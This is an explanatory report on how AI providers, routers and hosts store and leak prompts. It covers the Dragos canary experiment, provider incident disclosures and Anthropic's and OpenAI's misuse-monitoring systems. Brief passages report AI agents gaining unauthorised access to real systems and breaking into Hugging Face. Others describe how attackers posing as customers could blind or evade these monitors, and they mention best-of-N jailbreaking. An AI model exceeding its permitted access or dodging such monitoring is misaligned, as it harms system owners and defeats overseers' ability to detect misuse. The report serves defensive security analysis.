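Deleting names makes it hard to follow one person through a log. Tokenisation instead replaces each value with a stand-in called a token, which is unrelated to the word fragments that models read. Yashwant and colleagues use numbered labels, so a referee named in a CV becomes PERSON_3 wherever the name appears. Their software gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same label but gives "Andre" alone a different one, so a reader might count one man as two.

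In a log, the company can replace original values with random tokens and keep the table that links them in a separate, better protected system. In the poisoned proposal case, an authorised investigator could look up the outside email address and find out where the customer list went. If a customer asks for deletion, the company can delete the row in the table and leave the log entry untouched. This helps when the log is tamper-evident, since removing an entry would look like tampering. But anyone who steals both the log and the table can reverse every token.

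Tokenisation can replace only the secrets that are detected, so the 1,000 missed ones would still be in plain text. Detection can also spread the data, because cloud services that find personal data must first receive the text (*SurrogateShield*, 2026).

### Keyed and unkeyed hashes

Hashing removes the need for the table, because the software computes the stand-in from the value itself. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but an attacker can still hash guesses and look for a match, as with hashed prompts, and short values are especially easy to guess.

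A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, has only a billion possible values. An attacker with the log can hash each one and look for matches. This takes 100 seconds at ten million hashes a second, which an ordinary computer can manage, and less than a second on a good graphics card. The attacker can reuse the results for every Social Security number in the log.

Adding a random salt, an extra string that the software stores beside each hash, doesn't solve this. The attacker has to repeat the 100-second search for each entry, and the company can no longer tell that two entries have the same number.

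A keyed hash mixes in a secret key:

- Unkeyed: *h* = H(number)
- Keyed: *h* = HMAC(key, number)

H is a public hash function, and HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash function with a key. The attacker can still list all billion numbers but can't compute their hashes without the key. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. If the key leaks, the attacker only has to try a billion numbers, which takes minutes. A key stored in the same database as the log therefore protects very little, because an intruder like the one at Lilli would find both.

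Two weaknesses remain even when the key is safe. Equal values have equal hashes, so anyone reading the log can see how often the same person appears. If they can also use the service, they can enter a suspected number and check whether its hash matches an earlier one. This is easy for one number but impractical for a billion. Changing the key every month limits both problems, but an investigator must then search each month separately.

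Even an unkeyed hash protects a long random value, such as an API key with 40 random characters, because there are too many possibilities to guess. A list of such hashes can help a company check whether a stolen key ever appeared in its prompts. Names, phone numbers and most passwords that people make up need a keyed hash.

### Encryption, access and retention

Ordinary disk encryption would not have helped DeepSeek. It protects data on a stolen disk, but a running database decrypts the data for anyone who can query it, and anyone could query DeepSeek's. Encryption helps in this situation only if the application encrypts the text before writing it, with a key that the database never receives.

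This works particularly well for operators' logs. The application can encrypt entries with a public key, which can't decrypt them, while a separate system that only investigators can use holds the matching private key. A visitor to the database would find only unreadable text, and someone who later broke into the application couldn't read old entries. However, engineers can no longer search the text directly.

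Chat history is harder to protect with encryption, because the service has to decrypt it every time a user opens a conversation. If Lilli had encrypted messages in the application, someone who copied rows straight from the database could not have read them. But CodeWall's agent also found a flaw that let it see individual employees' search histories, and a flaw of this kind can make an application show decrypted text to the wrong person. Using a separate key for each customer at least limits how much data one stolen key can decrypt.

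Simple access limits would have prevented several of these leaks. DeepSeek and Vyro needed a password and a firewall, and 302.ai needed to make its bucket private. Companies can also search from outside for their own exposed systems, as Wiz did for DeepSeek's. Search engines that list internet-connected devices had found Vyro's database by mid-February 2025, months before Malwarebytes wrote about it. In the LiteLLM case, the readers had valid logins, so the useful limit is to give fewer people access to traces. Write access should be limited separately, because an application needs to add log entries but rarely to change them. The part of Lilli that saved searches had no need to edit system prompts.

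Short retention reduces what someone can take in one visit. If redaction misses 1,000 secrets a day, a seven-day log holds 7,000 and a 30-day log holds 30,000. But the newest entries tend to be the most useful to a thief, because recent keys and login tokens probably still work. Although Vyro's logs went back a week at most, a visitor who returned every two days could have collected nearly everything logged while the database was open.

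A company can delete the full text of prompt logs after a few days but keep the metadata and keyed hashes longer, so that investigators still have some evidence. This is harder to do with chat history, because users expect to find their old conversations.

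## The Dragos test of where prompts go

Wiz found DeepSeek's database because the database was exposed to the internet. Outsiders usually can't tell when a company quietly keeps prompts or passes them to someone else. From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security firm Dragos and creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, led a team that tested for this. They sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets, which security researchers call canaries, and watched for anyone using them.

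Strangers used many of the secrets in the prompts. Dragos published its results on 19 November, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Soon afterwards OpenRouter, which had carried many of the prompts, removed three of its suppliers.

OpenRouter is a router, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one API key. It passes each request to a hosting provider that runs the model, often choosing among several with different prices. Some marketplaces also let resellers compete for the traffic. A prompt may therefore go through a router, a reseller and a host before it reaches a model, and each of them can read it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent this because the encrypted connection ends at the router, which holds the request in plain text before sending it on.

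### One secret, one request

Each prompt contained a web address that existed nowhere else, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The canaries also included links to private code repositories.

UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article, reports that Moore put each secret in a single request to a single provider. Dragos could therefore trace any secret that somebody used to its prompt, model and route. If Moore had sent the same AWS key to ten providers, a login with that key would not have shown which of the ten routes leaked it. Nobody could plausibly have guessed the secrets, and if someone had stolen Dragos's own list of them, secrets from every route would probably have been used.

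A route can still include several companies, and a used canary doesn't show which of them leaked it. Moore narrowed down the source by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers. If three resellers all pass requests to the same host, and strangers use only the canaries sent through the second, that reseller is the likely source, because the host handled all three sets.

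The team also tried to identify the companies on each route. When a request fails, the error message can contain another company's error message. When a prompt includes the address of an image on the researchers' server, the system that downloads the image contacts that server. With these clues the team mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify. A customer on one of those routes can't ask every company involved what it keeps.

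### About 200 stolen AWS keys

Dragos found signs that intruders had broken into at least three hosting providers. In the largest case, the intruders took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours, and the planted keys were used for tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

The intruders looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to enable models in Bedrock, the service the thieves in Permiso's cases were after. They also tried to create their own users in the accounts, which would have let them keep access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. By November they were using ARTEX, an AI-driven program for probing computer systems, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

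The accounts were empty, so these thefts did no damage. But the hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too. None of the three providers knew about the break-in until Dragos told them.

Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model, because the host had rejected them first. Moore concludes that the intruders were copying requests at the point where they entered the host's systems. If so, the intruders could have stolen customers' prompts even from a host that kept no prompt log.

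### Resellers with ordinary logging

The second finding was that several resellers on an inference marketplace, where companies charge to run models, could read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, using the standard logging features of their software. According to UA.News, Moore concluded that some of these resellers passed data to people who later used the planted credentials.

Software with such features is easy to get. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) describes a separate market of relays, servers that let people in China use American models through shared accounts. The security firm Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 of them. Of the first 10,867, 87% ran a free program called sub2api, whose latest version includes a feature for auditing prompts. Operators may not use the feature, and Team Cymru couldn't see the prompts. The model provider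 sees the relay but not the people using it, so it can't tell from its records whose text it received.

A very low price can be a warning sign. Poison Claude, a service advertised on underground forums, charges 5–15% of the official price for Anthropic's models and pays for them with free trial credit from AWS accounts. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) quotes the security company Okta, which says the operator of such a service sees every prompt and could leak or sell the data. A customer who puts a working password in a prompt is trusting an operator whose business depends on abusing another company's free credit.

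### Secret links opened from a model developer's systems

Many Chinese developers publish their models so that other companies can run them. A customer might choose an American host for such a model to keep the developer from seeing the prompts. Moore found that some American hosts forwarded the requests to the developer anyway.

Systems belonging to one Chinese developer opened the planted links in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a Czech summary of the same Ars Technica article, names the developer as MiniMax and says the data reached it through AtlasCloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter.

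The higher figure for private requests is odd. The setting can't have helped much, but it didn't necessarily make things worse. A router's privacy setting changes which hosts can receive a request, so the private requests may have gone more often to a host that forwarded them.

The two-thirds figure also doesn't measure how much the developer stored, because a system can open a link while processing a prompt and then delete everything. Such a visit would still show that the developer had received the text, which is bad enough for a customer who had paid an American host to run the model.

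Later visits are better evidence of storage, because someone on the route must have kept the text. Strangers opened some links several days after Moore had sent them with zero retention switched on. In one case, somebody in China opened a link 24 days after the request, and several other devices opened it afterwards. Another link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

Even a late visit doesn't prove that the host kept a prompt longer than it promised. An intruder can copy a request in the few seconds before the host deletes it and use the secret a month later. An earlier canary test had the same problem. According to a post on Poliverso, researchers at the security firm watchTowr saved a canary AWS key on a website that formats code and set the saved text to expire after 24 hours. Somebody used the key after 48 hours. The site may have kept the text too long, but it also published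 a page of recent links, so a thief could have copied the key on the first day.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems. Moore's comparison of routes somewhat supports this, because a leak inside the router should have exposed secrets sent to all its hosts.

Customers who buy directly from a model provider get zero retention through their contract, while OpenRouter offers it as a setting. When the setting is on, OpenRouter sends requests only to endpoints with a zero-retention policy. An endpoint is one host's offer of one model. OpenRouter doesn't count prompt caches in the host's memory as retention. It also announced an exception from 27 October 2026, under which it screens all requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags.

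The setting picks hosts that have promised not to store prompts, and the router has to check whether they keep that promise. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass validation. Some of the removals were precautions, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and adopted Dragos's canary method as a permanent check on where hosts send requests.

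Reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing the news site BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three. The magazine treats the disclosures that Together AI, Phala and Novita posted, which are not in dispute, as a separate matter. Until OpenRouter names the companies it removed, it is best to treat their identities as unconfirmed.

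These are not necessarily the three hosts where Dragos found intruders. Novita described a mistake in its own settings, with no intruder.

### What Together AI, Phala and Novita said

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, sent through OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
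| Novita | A wrong setting forwarded requests to MiniMax | Some requests for MiniMax models, including those from OpenRouter | 28 May to 11 November |

At Together AI, an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a GitHub code repository, and the outsider used it to reach the samples. Deleting prompts straight after processing would have left nothing to download.

It probably wouldn't have protected Phala's customers, because an attacker who controls the machine that answers requests can read each one as it arrives. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The dates fit the theft of about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, but that isn't enough to show that Phala was the host in that case.

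For about five and a half months, Novita mistakenly sent some of its customers' prompts to a second company with its own rules on storage. No attacker was involved. Deleting the prompts from Novita's own servers could not remove anything the second company had kept. The period includes all four months for which Moore counted visits from the Chinese developer's systems, so Novita's mistake may explain some of those visits.

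A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completes security tests, after what it described as an incident involving a third party. All four say they are tightening their controls and their retention or deletion rules. They advise customers to replace any password or key that may have been in an affected prompt.

### Why an unused canary proves little

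A canary sends an alert only when somebody uses it. A test like Moore's will therefore miss a host that stores every prompt for years, or trains a model on the prompts, if nobody tries the keys or opens the links. It will also miss a thief who wants business plans and ignores credentials, or one who suspects bait and leaves it alone.

The test misses a thief if none of the canaries sent down a route are used. As with sampled logs, if the thief uses only a share *q* of the secrets, the chance that all *n* canaries stay unused is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 each, though Moore's team probably didn't spread them evenly. With 1,000 canaries on a route, the test is almost certain to detect a thief who uses one secret in a hundred, but has a 37% chance of missing one who uses one in a thousand. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 canaries.

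For this reason, "at least three" compromised hosts is a minimum. It also can't be used to estimate an industry-wide rate, because the routes Moore tested are not a random sample of the ways people buy access to models. Moore's advice to buy directly from a major provider makes sense because fewer companies then handle the text, but the experiment doesn't show that major providers never leak or that most hosts do.

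### A test of 428 routers

Earlier in the year, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) had used canaries to test 428 routers for *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops built with Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Seventeen routers, or 4%, touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had let it see.

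All 17 routers that stole credentials were free, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. The 28 paid routers are too few to show whether paid routers are safer. If paid routers stole credentials as often as free ones, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding none that did so among 28. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% among paid routers.

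A router can also expose credentials when its operator is honest. Liu and colleagues set up weakly configured decoys to see whether apparently harmless routers would send traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran without asking its user to approve each step. A password can leak from such a session even if nobody pastes it in, because the agent's next request includes whatever files it has read.

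*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside sealed hardware that the router's operator can't look into, and reports that the design blocked all four kinds of attack in its tests. This would protect against theft by the router's operator, but not by an intruder at the host, where Dragos found the largest theft, unless the host used sealed hardware too.

### Planting canaries as a customer

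Moore recommends that companies plant their own canaries, and the security firm Thinkst gives away suitable ones. A company should use a different key for each provider it wants to check, for the same reason Moore used each secret only once. It can put the keys in files that its AI agents read and treat any login with one as a break-in.

This works best against thieves who try every key they find, as those in October may have done, and is much weaker against careful ones. A company with 20 canaries at one provider has an 18% chance of catching a thief who uses one in every hundred stolen secrets.

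Dragos also advises customers to filter secrets out of their prompts, which can interfere with the canary test. A filter that recognises AWS keys will remove the canary keys along with the real ones, so the customer has to exempt its canaries. Otherwise it may take the lack of alerts as evidence that its provider is keeping its promises.

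## Anthropic's 30-day retention and OpenAI's zero retention

Many of the hosts in the Dragos test had promised not to keep prompts. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped making that promise for its most capable models because it believed it couldn't catch some attackers without stored text. OpenAI kept offering zero data retention (ZDR) and designed another way to look for the same attackers. By late November each company had a system that lets some business customers store the text themselves while software searches it for signs of misuse.

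### The dispute from June to November

Under ZDR a provider can check each request for misuse while processing it, but must then discard the text. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* uses that term for models that are a large step up in ability and would do more harm in the wrong hands. Anthropic, or the cloud company through which a customer bought access, would keep every prompt and output for 30 days. Customers could keep ZDR by staying with older models, or turn on retention in only one workspace. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

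Anthropic had warned in a report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections in some detail. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, so a bank or law firm wants its own trained staff to check any alert. Anthropic wrote this account to introduce a product that met these objections, so it may have left out others.

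On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also noted, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR after all. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as Anthropic backing away after pushback from enterprises. That is fair about where the text is stored, but Anthropic still requires somebody to keep it for 30 days.

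OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, and Anthropic released its own system in public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference, which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while a model is processing them.

### The terms in force

By late November 2026, the two companies' terms had become much more similar. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless it has approved a customer for stricter terms. Approved customers choose between zero data retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse logs, but ZDR also stops OpenAI's main text services from saving responses for later use.

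| Arrangement | Where the text is | The provider's access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI can use it to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not kept after the request | None |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Automated systems, not staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it |
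| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged text | Staff can review it |
| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | Anthropic or the cloud company, 30 days | Automated systems; approved staff in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (beta) | The customer's cloud storage, 30 days | Automated systems, not staff |
| Anthropic, temporary ZDR for Fable models | Not kept after the request | None |

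The table leaves out the exceptions, such as suspected child abuse images, which apply even where the last column has "None".

Anthropic's Covered Models are now versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Only approved partners can use Mythos. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) offer covers the three Fable models, and customers can generally use it only for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer.

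OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) has no end date, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. Those customers then fall under Private Retention or Safety Retention, where OpenAI holds some of their text. A company that chooses OpenAI for zero retention could therefore lose it for the model it wanted to use.

### Why Anthropic wanted stored text

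Anthropic's case for its June policy has three parts:

1. Some misuse is visible only across many requests.
2. Software can connect those requests only if someone has stored them.
3. Anthropic therefore has to keep prompts and outputs for a period, which it set at 30 days.

There is good evidence that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In September Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI agrees, although it had a commercial reason to deny the danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Houze described requests that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

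Some of Anthropic's examples are stronger than others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safety limits. A provider could catch much of this without retaining the text, by counting how often its existing checks flag requests from one account. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests by risk, even for customers with ZDR. Spying is harder to catch this way because each request may pass every check, leaving no flags to count.

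A rough calculation shows how much the extra requests help. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to take a suspicious step, such as asking which software a server runs. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 3 in 100,000. Ten different such steps multiply the original odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises the chance to about 37%.

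This assumes that the steps are independent, but they aren't, because a company's own security testers go through the same ten steps in the same order as an attacker would. The real chance would be lower than 37%, so even a good monitor will accuse many innocent customers. Testers differ from attackers in having permission, and the best evidence of that is usually at the customer's company.

Both companies also want to catch agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. These incidents show that the danger is real, but they don't show that checking each request separately would have missed it.

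Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. This is true, but the system could store a risk score for each account, or a list of the kinds of harm its checks suspected, and delete the prompts.

Scores contain only what their designers thought to measure, which is a serious drawback. If Anthropic learns about a new kind of attack, it can search stored text for earlier examples, but it can't calculate a new score from prompts it has deleted. Summaries would preserve more detail than scores, but a good summary of a confidential contract is also confidential. So Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping text, though it didn't say in its announcement how many more attacks it catches this way.

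Anthropic doesn't explain in its retention policy why it chose 30 days. An attacker who waits six weeks between steps would get around the limit, and a shorter period might be enough to cover an attack that takes a weekend. OpenAI also keeps its standard logs for up to 30 days, so Anthropic may have chosen the number partly out of habit.

The weakest part is the conclusion that Anthropic itself has to keep the text. Automated checks need to read the text, but they can do so in the customer's storage. OpenAI based its August design on this, and Anthropic accepted it two weeks later. However, when the text moves to the customer, the provider's staff can no longer read a suspicious conversation, and it becomes harder to notice that one thief is using keys from 50 different customers. OpenAI counts attackers who coordinate across accounts among the risks that call for monitoring across requests,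 but it didn't say in August whether its software may compare one customer's text with another's.

### What happens to a request at OpenAI

A request under Private Safety Processing first goes through the same automated checks as any other. OpenAI's systems then analyze it together with related requests, which requires stored text. In August, OpenAI said that customers with ZDR keep this text on infrastructure they control. It was also developing an option to store the text on its own systems, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

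When the automated systems find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert that contains only a category and a severity, for example "cyberattack, high". The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses its version to decide whether to act against the account, without its staff seeing the text. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal and choose which records to share.

OpenAI's current terms for Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, differ slightly from the August description. They say the text is kept in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages, and that staff can't review it "unless required by applicable law". That exception makes sense only if OpenAI can sometimes obtain readable text, which is hard to reconcile with the customer alone holding the keys. The two descriptions may refer to different options. The terms refer customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical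 white paper, and a customer who cares about the keys should get written confirmation of who holds them.

Private Retention also may not keep everything. OpenAI says its Decisions service follows the same policy, and for that service it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A sampled log could easily lack one step of a slow attack.

### What happens to a request at Anthropic

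Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) has three optional parts: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. A company can choose only the parts it needs, so knowing that a supplier "uses EFS" isn't enough to tell where the text is stored.

When all three are switched on, a copy of each conversation goes to the customer's storage at Amazon or Google. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and the reply. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies after the transfer. Metz reports that the cloud service then runs Anthropic's software to scan the stored text in occasional 15-minute sessions.

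If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, each case contains its status, the category of harm and the IDs of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or replies, so a security team can safely load it into its usual alert software. Anthropic also receives an alert, but not the text. The team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

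Who runs the checks depends on where the customer buys Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the cloud company runs them on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, and the text never leaves its environment. Microsoft's platform doesn't have the system yet.

Reports conflict on whether the customer can read the stored records. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations. Both could be correct if the team uses the identification numbers to find the same conversations in the company's ordinary logs. Then a company that logs no text would receive alerts it couldn't investigate. Permiso's clients had a similar problem, because they knew that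 a stranger was using their models but not for what. Before relying on the system, a company should trigger a test alert and try to read the conversation behind it.

### Encryption keys and hardware checks

A customer that holds the encryption key can withdraw it to cut off access to old records, and can often see when somebody uses it. But the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to search it, so the customer still has to trust that the software sends out only the alert.

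Customers can check part of this with confidential computing, which runs the software in sealed hardware, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes for routers. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the program, and the customer's system compares it with the expected one before releasing a key. If someone had changed the monitoring software to copy prompts, the fingerprints would not match and the customer's system would withhold the key.

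Neither company mentioned attestation when it announced its monitoring system, but OpenAI is working on it. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that techniques such as attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

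Every new version of a program has a new fingerprint, which makes updates difficult. If customers have to approve each version, a provider that discovers a new attack may not be able to look for it everywhere until every customer agrees. If customers accept whatever version the provider approves, they have to trust the provider again.

Private Inference applies confidential computing to the model itself. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compares it to the way Apple handles Siri requests in the cloud. Private Inference is in a closed test, so most customers still have to trust what OpenAI tells them about what happens to a prompt while a model processes it.

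### Logging who reads the logs

By default, no Anthropic employee can read conversations kept under the company's standard 30-day retention. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. Anthropic records every access in a log that it calls "tamper-proof" and that reviewers can't suppress or change.

Making the log tamper-proof is sensible, since staff who could erase their own entries could hide what they had accessed. But even if reviewers cannot alter the log, someone who administers the underlying system may still be able to. The log also covers only the controlled route, so a person who found another way to the data might not appear in it. Eligible customers can ask for access transparency logs, which should let them see when staff opened their data. Anthropic produces those logs too, so a customer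 would have no way to notice a missing entry.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer sets up the audit logging for its own storage, so a read by the monitoring software can leave a record that Anthropic doesn't control. That record is better evidence than a provider's log of its own activity. It is less independent on Bedrock, where AWS runs the monitoring, the storage and the logging.

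OpenAI doesn't mention a log of staff access in its description of Safety Retention, the arrangement under which its employees can review flagged text.

### A false alarm at a bank

Suppose a bank's security team spends two weeks using an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the bank's payment system. Each request seems ordinary, but together they look like an attack, and the monitoring software raises an alarm.

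Under Anthropic's standard retention, an approved reviewer can open the conversations. If the team told the agent that the test was authorised, the reviewer may be able to close the case without calling the bank. But someone outside the bank will then have read a list of its weaknesses. Anthropic can also keep flagged text for longer than 30 days.

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only that the account shows signs of a severe cyberattack. Its staff can't see the authorisation, so they might restrict the account before the bank has explained. The bank can investigate in its own systems and appeal. To protect its secrets, it could send a signed test plan instead of the prompts, but OpenAI would have to trust the plan. The testers may lose days in the meantime.

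Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank receives a Safety Case, looks up the conversations and reports that its own team was responsible. Metz reports that the customer decides how to respond, so a false alarm may disrupt the work less here. Anthropic didn't describe a formal appeal in its September announcement. Instead, the bank's people, who know about the test, judge the alert first.

### A thief with the bank's key

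Suppose a thief steals the bank's API key and uses a group of agents to attack 50 other companies. With standard retention, Anthropic has all the evidence from its own service in one place, so its reviewers can see which companies are under attack, warn them, and search other customers' traffic for the same tools.

With either of the newer systems, the provider can still act on the alert and block the key, which is the most urgent step. But the names of the 50 victims are in the bank's storage, and the bank has to find them. If the alert arrives on a Friday night and the team reads it on Monday, the search for victims starts only after the weekend. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue. Gogia argues that zero retention also moves the work of gathering evidence to the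 customer. A bank can hire people for this, but a 30-person software company probably can't.

The evidence is also scattered if the thief has keys from many customers. Each company has only the evidence from its own account and may not recognise that it is part of a larger attack. The provider can see that several customers had a "cyberattack" alert on the same day, but it can't read the text to find out whether one person caused them all.

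Victims of attacks by AI agents have a similar problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the evidence of why they did it came from OpenAI's records. If the agents had belonged to a customer with zero retention, Hugging Face would have had to ask that customer for the evidence.

### A customer who is the attacker

Both newer systems rely on the customer being honest. If a criminal group sets up a front company and gets approval for one of them, the alerts go to the attackers. They learn which of their activities the software detected and can change their methods. They can also report that the activity was legitimate, or appeal and submit only harmless records.

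The attackers also control the storage. The owner of a cloud account can usually delete its files or withdraw a key, which would leave the monitoring software with nothing to search. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained in its announcement what happens then. A sensible rule would cut off access to the model when the records disappear. An unreadable storage format, like the one Exame describes, would make the records harder for the attackers to edit but not to delete.

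The provider can still check individual requests and suspend an account based on its own alerts. OpenAI can also impose Safety Retention if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It then keeps the text its classifiers flag, which its staff can read. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, and a customer who was misusing the service would presumably stop. Safety Retention also can't recover prompts sent before the notice.

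Both companies reduce this risk by checking who is eligible for these arrangements. A bank with a known address is much less likely to be an attacker than an account opened yesterday. One employee could still misuse the model, and if that employee also receives the alerts, the bank may never find out. A company using either system should send its alerts to people who don't run the agents.

### What providers keep under zero retention

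The promise applies only to certain products and has exceptions even there. Consumer ChatGPT plans have never had ZDR. For business customers who do have it, OpenAI or Anthropic may still keep the following:

- Images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive and keeps suspected images for a person to review, whatever the customer's settings. US law requires OpenAI to report such material. Because a classifier makes the first decision, a harmless medical photograph could end up in front of a reviewer.
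- Text that the law requires a provider to keep, for instance under a court order.
- Text that Anthropic needs to combat misuse, under its general ZDR agreements. The company also keeps its safety classifiers' results.
- Flagged text from customers whom OpenAI has placed under Safety Retention.
- Application state, meaning data that a service saves because it needs it to work.

Application state is the easiest exception to overlook, because the customer's own developers create it. OpenAI's Conversations service keeps messages until the customer deletes them, and its file storage does the same with files unless the customer sets an expiry time. ZDR does not cover either service, or batch processing, which handles many requests together. An organisation with ZDR can therefore leave a contract on OpenAI's servers indefinitely if one developer uploads it as a file without an expiry time.

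Services eligible for zero retention still store some data for a short time. When a developer runs a request in the background, OpenAI's Responses service saves the answer to disk for about ten minutes so that the application can collect it. OpenAI keeps audio replies for an hour. Encrypted copies of cached intermediate results can stay on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, the company that runs the tool receives the data and applies its own rules.

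Anthropic's new system has similar gaps. According to Exame, on Anthropic's own platform it covers requests through the Messages service but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of its managed agents. These probably include long documents and the work of agents that run for hours. So a company that moves an application from simple requests to managed agents should check again how its data is retained, even if it uses the same model under the same contract.

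## What the law says must be kept and deleted

Anthropic set its own 30-day retention period and changed the arrangement when customers objected, but legal requirements are harder to change. From December 2027, the European Union will require many organisations to keep the logs of certain AI systems for at least six months. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Courts can impose further requirements. In May 2025, one ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

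### Who has to keep logs under the AI Act

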